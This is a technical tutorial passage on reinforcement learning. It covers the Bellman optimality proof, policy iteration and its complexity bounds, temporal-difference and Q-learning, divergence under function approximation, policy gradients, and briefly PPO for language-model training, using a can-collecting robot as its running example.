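It remains to show that no other policy does better, even one that acts at random, changes over time or uses the full history. Suppose an agent follows such a rival policy for one step from s, then stops and receives w(s′) as a final payment. Its expected total is an average, over the actions it might take, of r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) w(s′). An average can't exceed the maximum, and the maximum is w(s). Now let the agent continue for a second step before it stops. By the same argument, that step and the payment after it are together worth at most w(s′), so the total is still at most w(s). After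 k steps,

E[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹R_k + γᵏ w(S_k)] ≤ w(s)

As k grows, the last term goes to zero and the rest approaches the rival's expected return. So no policy has a higher expected return from s than w(s), which π achieves. This holds for every s with the same π, so w = v*.

The proof also explains why more complicated policies have no advantage. Randomising between actions only averages their values, so it can't do better than the best of them. Remembering the past doesn't help, because the present state already determines the probabilities of everything that follows. Changing the rule over time doesn't help either, because when the number of steps is infinite, the same problem remains at every step. With a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many are left, as it did for the robot on a low battery.

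The best choices in different states don't conflict. Raising the value of one state can raise the values of the states that lead to it but never lower them, because transition probabilities are never negative.

There may be more than one optimal policy. At γ = 2/3, waiting and recharging are equally good when the battery is low, so any random mixture of them is also optimal. A policy can also be optimal from one starting state without being optimal from all. At γ = 0.5, a robot that starts with a low battery does best to wait forever. Its battery is then never high, so the action its policy chooses for a high battery doesn't affect its return. The theorem guarantees a policy that is optimal from every starting state.

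### What the theorem assumes

The proof relies on four premises: finite sets of states and actions, a γ below 1, a Markov reward and a Markov state.

With finitely many actions, some action always achieves the maximum. If an agent could instead choose any positive whole number n and receive a reward of 1 − 1/n, a larger n would always be better, so no policy would be optimal. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) shows that, in more general settings, there is still a fixed policy whose value is as close to the best as one likes, and one that is exactly optimal if some action achieves the maximum in each state. The proof in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming* (2023) uses actions that fall short of the best by at most ε(1−γ) at each step. With discounting, these shortfalls add up to at most ε.

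If γ were 1, applying T might not bring two lists closer together. For a robot that waits when its battery is low, the Bellman equation would be v(low) = 1 + v(low), which has no solution. If waiting had a reward of 0, the equation would become v(low) = v(low), and every number would solve it. Episodic tasks can avoid this problem if every policy eventually reaches the end.

The reward must depend only on the current state and action, or r(s,a) is not well defined. Suppose the office rewarded only every third search. The reward for searching on a high battery would then depend on how many searches came before, and the best action could depend on it too. As with the ageing battery, adding the count to the state would fix this.

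A robot without access to the Markov state stands at one of two doors that look identical to its camera, and it can turn left or right.

| Door | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|
| east | reward 1, arrives at the west door | reward −1, returns to the east door |
| west | reward −1, returns to the west door | reward 1, arrives at the east door |

If the robot could tell the doors apart, it would turn left at the east door and right at the west door, and at γ = 0.9 its return would be 10 from either. But if its state is only the camera image, the two doors are the same state, and a deterministic policy has to make the same turn at both. Starting from the east door, always turning left gives a reward of 1 and then −1 at every later step, for a return of −8. Starting from the west door, its return is −10. Always turning right gives −10 from the east door and −8 from the west door. Tossing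 a coin at every step has an expected return of 0 from either door, so here a random policy beats every deterministic one.

The robot also no longer has a policy that is best from both doors. Among policies that use only the image, the best from the east door turns left with probability 0.528 and has a return of 0.03. From the west door, the same policy has a return of −0.08, which is worse than tossing a coin.

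Memory now helps as well, because the robot is always at the west door after a left turn and at the east door after a right turn. It only needs to remember its last turn and alternate. If it starts with a left turn, its return is 10 from the east door and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 from the west door.

The proof relies on choosing the best action separately in each state. It fails here because the robot cannot choose separately for the two doors, and a turn that is correct at one is wrong at the other. Once the state includes the robot's last turn, it is Markov from the second step on, and the theorem applies again.

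## Policy iteration: why repeated improvement reaches the best policy

A policy that is greedy with respect to v* is optimal, but the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation makes v* hard to compute directly. Policy iteration instead works with one fixed policy at a time. Computing that policy's values only requires solving linear equations. The algorithm then uses those values to choose a better policy, and repeats the process.

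### The policy improvement theorem

Suppose an agent follows a policy π, and in some state s there is an action a with q_π(s,a) > v_π(s). Taking a once and then going back to π is better than following π throughout. It is less obvious that the agent should take a every time it reaches s, because q_π(s,a) assumes that it goes back to π afterwards. Changing the action in several states at once looks riskier still, since each action value takes the old actions everywhere else for granted. The policy improvement theorem shows that both kinds of change are safe:

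If q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s, then v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) in every state s. The second inequality is strict in any state where the first is strict.

The proof delays the return to π by one step at a time. All expectations below start from S₀ = s.

v_π(s) ≤ q_π(s, π′(s))

= E_π′[R₁ + γ v_π(S₁)]

≤ E_π′[R₁ + γ q_π(S₁, π′(S₁))]

= E_π′[R₁ + γR₂ + γ² v_π(S₂)]

≤ … ≤ E_π′[R₁ + γR₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹R_k + γᵏ v_π(S_k)]

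The first line is the assumption, and the second is the definition of q_π. The third applies the assumption again, in whatever state the agent has reached. The last line is the expected return of an agent that follows π′ for k steps and π from then on. As k grows, this return never falls, and its final term goes to zero because v_π is bounded and γ is below 1, so the return approaches v_π′(s).

For example, a robot that starts with a high battery and always waits has a return of 10. If it searches on the first step and waits afterwards, the return is 11. Searching on the second step too, if the battery is still high, raises the return to 11.45, and doing the same on the third step raises it to 11.65. If the robot always searches when the battery is high, the return is 11.82.

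The size of the gain has an exact formula. It is the expected discounted sum of the advantages of the new actions, measured with the old values:

v_π′(s) − v_π(s) = E_π′[ Σ_t γᵗ ( q_π(S_t, A_t) − v_π(S_t) ) ]

This holds because each advantage is an expected reward plus γv_π(S_t+1) minus v_π(S_t), so the v_π terms cancel between neighbouring steps and leave only the return and −v_π(s). If no advantage is negative, the changes together can't make the policy worse. An algorithm can therefore switch to an improving action in some or all of the states that have one, and the policy will improve. *Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (2022) treats all these algorithms as one family. Howard's version, the usual one, switches to the best action in every state that has an improving action.

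### The algorithm and its stopping rule

Start from any deterministic policy π and repeat three steps:

1. Evaluate: solve the Bellman equation for π to get v_π.
2. Improve: in each state, find the action with the highest r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v_π(s′).
3. If π already takes a best action in every state, stop. Otherwise, switch to the greedy policy and go back to step 1.

When the algorithm stops, v_π(s) equals the maximum of q_π(s,a) over actions in every state. That is the Bellman optimality equation, which has only one solution, so v_π = v*. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it, so policy iteration can't get stuck at a policy that is only better than its neighbours, as many search methods can.

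The algorithm always stops. Each round before the last raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so no policy can come up twice, and with n states and k actions in each there are only kⁿ deterministic policies. (This assumes that the rewards stay the same from round to round.)

Sutton and Barto warn in an exercise that their pseudocode may never terminate, because it stops only when no action changes and could switch forever between equally good policies. For example, at γ = 2/3, waiting and recharging tie for the robot on a low battery, so a program that broke ties at random might keep alternating between them. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, avoid this by keeping the current action whenever it is among the best. If the program computes values only approximately, tied actions can also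 appear to differ slightly, so it should switch only when the gain is larger than its error.

Ties are not rare. In one of the textbook's examples, a gambler bets on a biased coin until he has $100 or nothing, and a family of betting policies is optimal.

### The robot's full solution

Starting from "always wait" with γ = 0.9, policy iteration evaluates three policies. Each column gives the action values under one of them.

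| Battery | Action | Always wait | Search on high, wait on low | Search on high, recharge on low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 11 | 11.82 | 13.79 |
| high | wait | 10 | 11.64 | 13.41 |
| low | search | 8.5 | 9.32 | 11.29 |
| low | wait | 10 | 10 | 12.17 |
| low | recharge | 9 | 10.64 | 12.41 |

Under the policy of always waiting, the value is 10 whether the robot's battery is high or low. When the battery is high, searching is worth 11, so the robot switches to searching. Waiting is still the best action when the battery is low, because recharging uses a step that earns no reward, and a high battery is worth no more than a low one to a robot that never searches.

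The new policy has values of (11.82, 10). Because a full battery is now worth more, the value of recharging rises to 10.64, and the robot switches to recharging as well. The third policy has values of (13.79, 12.41). No action in the last column has a higher value than the one the robot already takes in that state, so the algorithm stops after two improvements.

Some starting policies lead to a less direct route. A robot that always searches has values of only (8.75, 6.25), because it often needs rescuing. Waiting on high would be worth 8.88 and recharging on low 7.88, so policy iteration adopts both actions. The values are then (10, 9), but searching on high would be worth 10.55 and waiting on low 9.1, so policy iteration changes both actions again. From "search on high, wait on low", it goes on to reach the optimal policy. The values rise in every round, even though searching on high and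 recharging on low both leave the policy and later return.

### Jack's car rental

In Sutton and Barto's larger example, a manager named Jack runs two car rental locations. Each rental brings in $10, and moving a car between the locations overnight costs $2. On an average day, customers ask for three cars at the first location and four at the second, and return three to the first and two to the second. Each location holds at most 20 cars, and Jack can move at most five per night. The state is the number of cars at each location after closing time, so there are 21 × 21 = 441 states. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

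There are more than 10¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Policy iteration started from the policy that never moves a car and found the optimal policy after four improvements. The optimal policy moves cars mainly from the first location to the second, where customers take two more cars per day than they bring back.

### Value iteration and truncated evaluation

Evaluating a policy exactly takes a lot of computation, and the improvement step may not need exact values. In another of the textbook's examples, an agent moves at random on a four-by-four grid and receives a reward of −1 per move until it reaches one of two opposite corners. This takes 22 moves on average from the farthest squares, so their value is −22. The greedy policy for the random policy's values is optimal and needs at most three moves. Sutton and Barto computed these values by starting from zero and repeatedly applying the Bellman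 equation for the random policy. After three sweeps, the farthest squares still had a value of −3 instead of −22, but the greedy policy was already optimal.

The evaluation step can therefore stop early. If it stops after one sweep, the result is value iteration, which applies the Bellman operator T repeatedly. In 1978, Puterman and Shin described the intermediate versions, called modified policy iteration, which perform several sweeps for the current policy between improvements. All of these methods converge to an optimal policy in a finite discounted MDP.

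With n states and m state–action pairs, solving the linear equations by elimination takes about n³/3 multiplications, and comparing all the actions takes up to nm. In the car rental problem, Jack has at most eleven actions per state, so these come to about 29 million and 2 million. Policy iteration evaluated five policies, for a total of about 154 million multiplications. A sweep of value iteration takes only 2 million, so the same amount of computation would allow 72 sweeps. The optimal values go up to about $612, and starting from zero, the contraction bound requires 105 sweeps to bring the error below one cent. Policy iteration therefore needs somewhat less computation here, but the work of elimination grows with the cube of the number of states, so value iteration can need less in larger problems. A sweep that evaluates a single policy considers one action per state instead of eleven,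 which is why modified policy iteration is often faster than both. Sutton and Barto consider it unclear whether policy iteration or value iteration is better in general.

After the same number of rounds, policy iteration's values are always at least as high as those from repeatedly applying T, although this comparison doesn't count multiplications. Let π′ be the greedy policy for v_π. Then Tv_π is the expected return from following π′ for one step and π afterwards, which is at most v_π′ by the second line of the proof above. Starting from (10, 10), one application of T gives the robot (11, 10), whereas one round of policy iteration gives (11.82, 10). A second application of T gives (11.45, 10), and a second round of policy iteration gives (13.79, 12.41). Hansen and colleagues use this comparison to show that each round of policy iteration multiplies the largest shortfall from v* by at most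 γ.

Policy iteration also ends with an exact answer. Value iteration only approaches v*. Its greedy policy usually becomes optimal long before its values are accurate, but it is hard to detect when this has happened. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) points out that no known target accuracy, stated in terms of the problem's size and γ, guarantees an optimal policy. The gap between the best and second-best action can be as small as the rewards and probabilities allow.

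### Generalised policy iteration

An algorithm can update one state at a time in any order, instead of sweeping through all the states, and can mix evaluation and improvement freely, as long as it keeps coming back to every state. Sutton and Barto use the term generalised policy iteration for any combination of a process that moves the values towards those of the current policy and one that makes the policy greedy with respect to the current values.

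Policy evaluation and policy improvement each undo some of the other's work. Making the policy greedy changes the policy, so the old values are no longer correct for it. Correcting the values may then make a different action look best. If neither process changes anything, the values are correct for a policy that is greedy with respect to them, so they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. Almost all reinforcement learning methods fit this description, including those that estimate values from experience because they have no table of probabilities.

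### Policy iteration as Newton's method

Newton's method solves an equation F(v) = 0 by replacing F with its tangent at the current guess, solving the resulting linear equation and using the solution as the next guess. For the Bellman optimality equation, F(v) = Tv − v. For each choice of actions, the expression inside the maximum is linear in v, so at the current guess the tangent is the expression for the greedy policy π′:

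r_π′ + γP_π′ v − v

Setting this to zero gives v = (I − γP_π′)⁻¹ r_π′, which is v_π′. One Newton step is therefore one round of policy iteration. If two actions are tied, F has a kink there, and either action gives a usable tangent. For the robot at (10, 10), the tangent is the pair of equations for searching on high and waiting on low, whose solution is (11.82, 10).

Because T takes a maximum, it is never below the linear expression for any single policy. The solution to the linear equation can therefore be below v* but never above it. Once the greedy policy is optimal, that solution is v*, so the next step reaches it exactly, whereas Newton's method on a smooth curve only gets closer. This explains why policy iteration finishes abruptly, but there may be as many linear pieces as policies, and the geometry alone doesn't limit how many the algorithm goes through.

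### How many rounds it takes with a fixed discount factor

With n states and k actions in each, there are kⁿ policies, and policy iteration can take no more rounds than that. *Improved bound on the worst case complexity of Policy Iteration* (Hollanders, Gerencsér and colleagues, 2014) lowered this limit to roughly kⁿ/n × k/(k−1), the first improvement in fifteen years. For 20 states and two actions in each, the new limit is still about 100,000 rounds.

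Much better bounds exist if γ stays fixed while the problem grows. In *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial*, Ye (2011) proved that Howard's method then takes a number of arithmetic operations that is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, however large or finely specified the rewards and probabilities are. He bounded the number of rounds by an expression of order mn/(1−γ) × log(n/(1−γ)). Hansen and colleagues removed the factor n outside the logarithm and extended the result to two-player games.

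Their argument shows that policy iteration permanently discards actions at a steady rate. In a slightly simplified version, the loss of an action is v*(s) − q*(s,a), the expected return given up by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. A policy's shortfall from a given state is the discounted sum of the losses along its run. The discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ), so if the policy's largest shortfall is D, at least one of its actions has a loss of (1−γ)D or more. For the robot that always waits, waiting on a high battery has a loss of 0.38, and the discount weights add up to 10, which gives a shortfall of 3.79.

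Call that action a. Any later policy that still takes a has a shortfall at least as large as a's loss in the state where it takes a. Each round multiplies the largest shortfall by at most γ, so after k rounds it is at most γᵏD. Once γᵏ is below 1−γ, the shortfall is too small for the policy to still use a. At γ = 0.9 this takes 22 rounds, so the algorithm permanently rules out at least one more action every 22 rounds.

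Each state keeps at least one optimal action, so policy iteration has to rule out at most m − n actions. The bound is therefore 22 × 3 = 66 rounds for the robot, which took two improvements, and about 97,000 for the car rental problem, which took four. The bound is of order m/(1−γ) × log(1/(1−γ)), as Graur and colleagues also give for Howard's method.

Graur and colleagues base an algorithm on discarding actions. It computes approximate optimal values, uses them to identify an action that can't be optimal, deletes that action and repeats the process on the smaller problem. With value iteration as the approximate method, the time for solving linear equations is no longer multiplied by 1/(1−γ), as it is in the bound for Howard's method. A randomised version tests a randomly chosen policy in each round. This deletes more actions per round in expectation, so the number of rounds depends mainly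 on the number of states and hardly on the number of actions.

### Exponential worst cases when γ can approach 1

All these bounds on Howard's method grow in proportion to 1/(1−γ) or faster, so they give no useful limit when γ can be arbitrarily close to 1. For a long time it was unclear whether the method itself slowed down in such cases. Before 2010, the worst known examples for Howard's method took only n + 6 rounds.

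Fearnley (2010), in *Exponential Lower Bounds For Policy Iteration*, constructed problems with undiscounted total reward on which the number of rounds of policy iteration grows exponentially with the number of states, and argued that the same holds for average reward. On these problems, policy iteration behaves like a binary counter in which some states represent bits and the action chosen in each sets the bit to 0 or 1. The algorithm passes through every number the bits can represent.

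The construction depends on a weakness of one-step lookahead. Each bit has an action that leads to a valuable state with a tiny probability per step and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that keeps taking this action eventually reaches the state, and without discounting the delay does not reduce the total reward. But a single attempt almost always fails, so when the current policy does something else, the action appears to add less than one point, and any alternative that adds a full point looks better. Fearnley adds a chain of such alternatives, longer for the higher bits, so that each bit changes to 1 only after all the lower ones. That change then resets the lower bits to 0. Hollanders and others later extended the exponential result to discounted problems with γ very close to 1.

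These examples need random transitions, so they left open the case of deterministic MDPs, where each action leads to a single known state. Hansen conjectured in 2012 that Howard's method never takes more rounds on a deterministic MDP than the MDP has state–action pairs. In June 2025, *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025) raised the known worst case for average reward, but only to a number of rounds roughly proportional to the size of the input, which was still compatible with a polynomial limit.

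*Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, September 2026) settled the question. It constructs deterministic problems with at most two actions per state on which Howard's method takes exponentially many rounds, and similar ones for average reward, which refute the conjecture. These problems are also binary counters. Two groups of states each hold a copy of the current number. One group keeps the old number while the other computes the next, and then the first group copies the new number. Each addition of 1 takes five rounds. By the paper's formulas, a 30-bit counter needs 3,549 states and more than five billion rounds.

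On the same problems, the method needs exponentially many rounds just to close half the gap between the starting policy's value and the optimal value. Even with whole-number rewards between 0 and 88, the number of rounds can grow faster than any polynomial.

However, the discount factor in these examples is extremely close to 1. For the 30-bit counter, 1−γ is smaller than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰, so the examples don't contradict the bounds for fixed γ. Sutton and Barto write that dynamic programming finds an optimal policy in polynomial time "if we ignore a few technical details", and the size of γ is one of those details for Howard's method.

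Making fewer changes per round can help. Dantzig's rule, from the simplex method for linear programming, changes the action only in the state with the largest advantage, then evaluates the policy again. For the robot that always searches, recharging on low has the largest advantage (7.88 against 6.25). Making only that switch gives the optimal policy, whereas Howard's rule needed three improvements because it also changed the action on high. Post and Ye (2012) proved in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* that Dantzig's rule takes at most on the order of n³m² log² n rounds on deterministic problems, whatever the discount factor. Zhong and Ye attribute the difference to a lack of coordination, which they call "algorithmic anarchy", because Howard's rule chooses the best action for each state on the assumption that the other states' actions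 stay the same.

Linear programming can solve any MDP in polynomial time, but Sutton and Barto report that it becomes impractical at about a hundredth of the number of states that dynamic programming can handle.

The exponential examples rely on precisely tuned rewards, and there is some evidence that ordinary problems don't behave like them. In *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration*, Loff and Skomra (2026) study deterministic two-player games, which become deterministic MDPs when one player has no choices. They scale the payoffs to lie between −1 and 1 and add a small random error to each. With high probability, a version of policy iteration then solves the game in time polynomial in the number of states and in 1/ρ, where ρ is the standard deviation of the errors. The errors make near-ties between policies unlikely, so maximising discounted reward with a γ only moderately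 close to 1 gives the same optimal policies as maximising average reward. Bounds like the earlier ones apply for such a γ. The result covers only deterministic transitions. For problems with random transitions, such as Jack's, the evidence that policy iteration is fast at γ near 1 comes mainly from experience.

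## Learning values from experience, and what approximation costs

Policy iteration needs the robot's full table of rewards and transition probabilities. An agent without that table can still alternate between evaluation and improvement, but it has to estimate values from the states and rewards it encounters. If it estimates action values Q(s,a), it can improve its policy without lookahead by choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state.

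### Monte Carlo estimation

A value is an expected return, so the most direct estimate is an average of observed returns. In an episodic task, the agent follows its policy to the end of the episode, works out the return from each state it visited, and moves its estimate for that state towards the return:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The step size α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1/n on the nth visit, V is the plain average of the returns so far. When the average uses one return per episode, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes.

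Sutton and Barto used this method to evaluate a blackjack player who stops only on 20 or 21. The game has 200 states, and its rules are fully known, but calculating the probability of winning from each hand is laborious. Simulating hands is easy, and after 500,000 games the averages were very close to the true values. Monte Carlo methods estimate action values the same way, by keeping an average for each pair of state and action.

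The drawback is that the agent learns nothing until the episode ends. The can-collecting robot has no episodes, so it could never compute a complete return.

### Temporal-difference learning

The Bellman equation offers a way round this. The agent can replace the full return by the reward it has just received plus γ times its current estimate for the state it has just reached:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

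The quantity in brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error. The update uses one estimate to correct another, which is what bootstrapping means.

Sutton and Barto give the example of a driver who expects to be home in 30 minutes. After 25 minutes, the driver is stuck in a traffic jam and now expects to need another 25. A temporal-difference method immediately raises the original estimate towards 50 minutes, whereas a Monte Carlo method changes it only after the driver gets home.

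The two methods can also give different value estimates from the same data. Suppose an agent has recorded eight episodes. One started in state A, moved to state B with a reward of 0 and ended with another 0. The other seven started in B and ended at once, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. Both methods, applied repeatedly to these records, estimate the value of B as 3/4. For A, Monte Carlo gives 0, the only return observed from there. Temporal-difference learning gives 3/4, because A led to B. If the states are Markov, 3/4 is the better prediction because it uses all eight visits to B, even though 0 exactly matches the return recorded from A.

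For a fixed policy π, temporal-difference estimates stored in a table converge to v_π if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. In their experiments, Sutton and Barto found that these estimates usually converge faster than Monte Carlo estimates, but they know of no proof that this must happen.

### Q-learning

Chris Watkins's method of 1989, Q-learning, applies the same idea to the Bellman optimality equation:

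Q(Sₜ,Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ,Aₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ max_a Q(Sₜ₊₁,a) − Q(Sₜ,Aₜ)]

Suppose the robot currently estimates the value of recharging on a low battery at 0 and the value of the best action on a high battery at 10. It recharges, receives a reward of 0 and now has a high battery. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the update is

Q(low, recharge) ← 0 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0] = 0.9

A second recharge would raise the estimate to 1.71. If the estimate for a high battery stayed at 10, the estimate for recharging would approach 9. But the high-battery estimate is also changing, and as it approaches its correct value of 13.79, the estimate for recharging approaches 12.41. The robot can learn these values without transition probabilities, because more likely outcomes occur more often and so influence the estimates more.

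The maximum in the formula is taken over the possible next actions, whichever one the agent takes. Q-learning can therefore estimate the values of the optimal policy while the agent follows a different one, so it is called an off-policy method. Sutton and Barto compare it with Sarsa, an on-policy method that uses the estimate for the next action the agent takes. In their test, an agent walks beside a cliff, loses 100 points if it falls off, and moves at random on one step in ten. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its agent sometimes fell because of the random steps. Sarsa's estimates included the risk of those steps, so its agent took a longer, safer path and collected more reward during learning.

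### When Q-learning converges

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to q*(s,a) for every state and action, with probability 1, under these conditions:

- The environment is a finite MDP with bounded rewards and γ below 1, and the mean reward depends only on the state and action.
- A table holds a separate estimate for each state–action pair.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
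- For each pair, the step sizes on successive tries are below 1, their sum is infinite, and the sum of their squares is finite.

The last condition requires the step sizes to shrink, but not so fast that the initial guess permanently affects the estimate. With a step size of 1/(i+1)² on the ith try, for example, the initial guess always keeps at least half its weight. The estimates never settle if the step sizes don't shrink at all. With α fixed at 0.1, the robot's estimate for searching on a low battery would keep fluctuating by about 0.4 around its correct value of 11.29, because each search ends in either two cans or a rescue. A step size of 1/(i+1) meets both requirements.

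The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records the state, action, reward and next state from one step. To take an action in the game, a player searches down the deck from the most recent card for one with the same state and action. At each match, the player tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α, the step size used on that occasion. On heads, the player receives the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate. Watkins and Dayan show that the highest expected return in this game is exactly the current Q(s,a). As the deck grows, the game's probabilities and mean rewards approach those of the real environment, so its optimal values approach q*.

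Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee an optimal policy without infinitely many tries, because after any finite number, bad luck may have made the best action look inferior. An agent that never explores can fail even without bad luck. Suppose all the robot's estimates start at 0, its battery is high, and it happens to wait first. The reward of 1 raises its estimate for waiting to 0.1, while its estimate for searching stays at 0. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it will now wait forever. Its estimate for waiting will approach 10, and it will never discover that searching is worth 13.79. The usual remedy is again to take a random action occasionally.

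Even with exploration, Q-learning can favour the wrong action for a long time, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Sutton and Barto tested this with an agent that chose between ending the episode with a reward of 0 and moving to a state with many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1. Some of those actions had high estimates by chance, so the agent at first strongly preferred the worse option. Keeping two independent sets of estimates, one to pick the best action and the other to evaluate it, removed most of the problem.

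### When values no longer fit in a table

Games such as backgammon have far too many states for a table. The alternative is a formula with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, that computes an approximate value v̂(s,w) from a description of the state. Instead of changing one entry, the agent changes the parameters w:

w ← w + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ v̂(Sₜ₊₁,w) − v̂(Sₜ,w)] ∇v̂(Sₜ,w)

The gradient ∇v̂ is the direction of parameter change that increases the estimated value of the current state most quickly. Changing the parameters also changes the estimates for other states, which lets the agent generalise to states it has never seen but can also make learning unstable.

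The textbook's smallest example has two states and a single parameter w. The estimated value is w in the first state and 2w in the second, and the first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0. Suppose that w = 10, α = 0.1 and γ is almost 1. The agent moves from a state with an estimated value of 10 to one with an estimated value of 20, so the TD error is about 10, and w rises to about 11. This raises the second state's estimate to about 22, so the next TD error is about 11, and w rises to about 12.1. Each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1), so w grows without limit whenever γ is above 0.5, however small the step size α is.

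This growth requires a combination of three elements, which Sutton and Barto call the "deadly triad": function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy training. Suppose that under the policy being evaluated, the second state ends the episode with a reward of 0, so both true values are 0. Removing any one element then stops the growth:

- With a table instead of a shared parameter, the first estimate would rise from 10 towards 20 and stop there, because raising it would leave the second unchanged.
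- With complete returns instead of bootstrapping, the target would be 0, and w would fall from 10 to 9 to 8.1.
- With on-policy data, each visit to the second state would be followed by an update there too. The first update would raise w from 10 to 11, and the second would lower it to 6.6.

Off-policy data can leave out that second update. If the agent does something in the second state that the evaluated policy would never do, the method ignores the transition because it carries no information about that policy. No observed reward then corrects the second state's high estimate, which keeps raising the first state's estimate.

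This divergence can occur even without small steps or random data. Suppose the second state now returns to itself with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the episode, with γ = 0.9 and all rewards still 0. At w = 10, the estimates are 10 and 20. One exact application of the Bellman equation gives 18 and 16.2, which reduces the largest error from 20 to 18, as expected from the contraction argument for value iteration. But no single w produces both 18 and 16.2. The least-squares fit is w = 10.08, which raises the largest error to 20.16. Repeating the two steps makes w grow forever. If the fit instead gave the second state ten times the weight of the first, to match how often an agent following the policy would visit each state, w would fall to 8.34 and continue towards 0.

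Value estimates can diverge even when there are enough parameters to represent the true values exactly. This happens in a well-known counterexample by Leemon Baird, in which seven states share eight parameters.

Large problems need approximation, and bootstrapping often speeds up learning considerably, so off-policy training is the easiest of the three to give up. Sutton and Barto wrote that they knew of no case in which Q-learning diverged while the agent followed its own greedy policy with occasional random actions, but that nobody had proved it couldn't.

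### Losing the policy improvement theorem

Under function approximation, policy iteration isn't guaranteed to improve the policy, even if the values are accurate. The policy improvement theorem assumes that the agent can change its action in one state without changing its actions in others. When states share parameters, a change in one state may alter the policy in many.

Greedy improvement can cycle forever, as it does for the robot that can't distinguish two doors. If the robot always turns left, it soon reaches the west door and stays there, receiving −1 at every step. At that door, turning left is worth −10, while turning right once and then always left is worth −6.2, so turning right looks better. But the robot's camera image is the same at both doors, so it also turns right at the east door, where that is a mistake. It moves to the east door and stays there, again receiving −1 at every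 step. Turning left now looks better, so the robot switches back. Choosing each turn by tossing a coin would be better than either policy, but no greedy step leads to that policy.

Sutton and Barto write that "we have lost the policy improvement theorem" in control with function approximation, and that the loss affects total and average reward as much as discounted reward.

### Policy gradients

Another approach is to give the policy itself adjustable parameters θ and change them gradually in a direction that raises the expected return. This direction is hard to find because changing θ alters both the actions the agent takes and the states it reaches, and the effect on states depends on the unknown environment.

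The policy gradient theorem shows that the agent doesn't need to calculate the second effect separately. Start from v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) q_π(s,a) and differentiate with respect to θ. The rewards and transition probabilities don't depend on θ, so the result is

∇v_π(s) = Σ_a q_π(s,a) ∇π(a | s) + γ Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) ∇v_π(s′)

This has the form of a Bellman equation in which ∇v_π takes the place of the value and the first sum takes the place of the expected reward. Its solution is therefore the expected discounted sum of that first term along a run:

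∇v_π(s) = E_π[ Σ_t γᵗ Σ_a q_π(Sₜ,a) ∇π(a | Sₜ) ], starting from S₀ = s

The formula contains no derivative of the probability of reaching a state. An agent can estimate it by following its policy and recording what happens. Without discounting, the simplest such method, REINFORCE, makes this update for each step of a finished episode:

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ)

The update makes the action taken more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

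Policy gradient methods have a weaker guarantee than policy iteration. A small enough step along the true gradient raises the expected return from the chosen starting state, but it may lower the return from other states. The process can also stop at a local optimum, where every small change lowers the return but a larger one might not. Policy iteration with a table can't stop at such a point. However, policy gradient methods work with shared parameters and can learn policies that choose actions at random. Sutton and Barto tested REINFORCE, one such method, on a corridor of three states that look identical to the agent, one of which reverses the effect of its moves. The reward is −1 per step. An agent that goes right 95% of the time has an expected return below −44, and one that goes left 95% of the time has an expected return below −82. The best policy goes right about 59% of the time and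 has an expected return of about −11.6. With a good step size, REINFORCE approached this return within 1,000 episodes.

REINFORCE learns slowly because returns vary a lot. Subtracting a baseline b(s) from the return reduces this variation without changing the average update, because the action probabilities always sum to 1 and so the extra term averages to zero. Suppose the robot's battery is low, it waits or recharges with equal probability, and it acts optimally afterwards. The average return is 12.17 for waiting and 12.41 for recharging. Without a baseline, each update makes the action the robot took more likely, by almost the same amount for either action. With a baseline of 12.29, the average differences are −0.12 and +0.12, so waiting becomes less likely and recharging more likely.

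A learned value function is a natural baseline. It can also replace part of the return through bootstrapping, which reduces the variation further but introduces bias if the values are wrong. Methods that do this are called actor–critic methods. The actor is the policy and the critic is the value function.

### How language models are trained

Reinforcement learning for language models uses the policy gradient rather than Q-learning's maximum over actions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. A learned reward model or an automatic checker provides the reward, often only at the end of the text. Current methods differ mainly in how they estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better it was than the policy's average choice.

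Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in early training from human feedback, learns a critic. With δₜ for the TD error at step t, it estimates the advantage as

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

The advantage estimate is a single TD error at λ = 0. At λ = 1, the critic's intermediate estimates cancel, leaving the full return minus the critic's value as a baseline. PPO also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective, because the pre-update policy generated the data.

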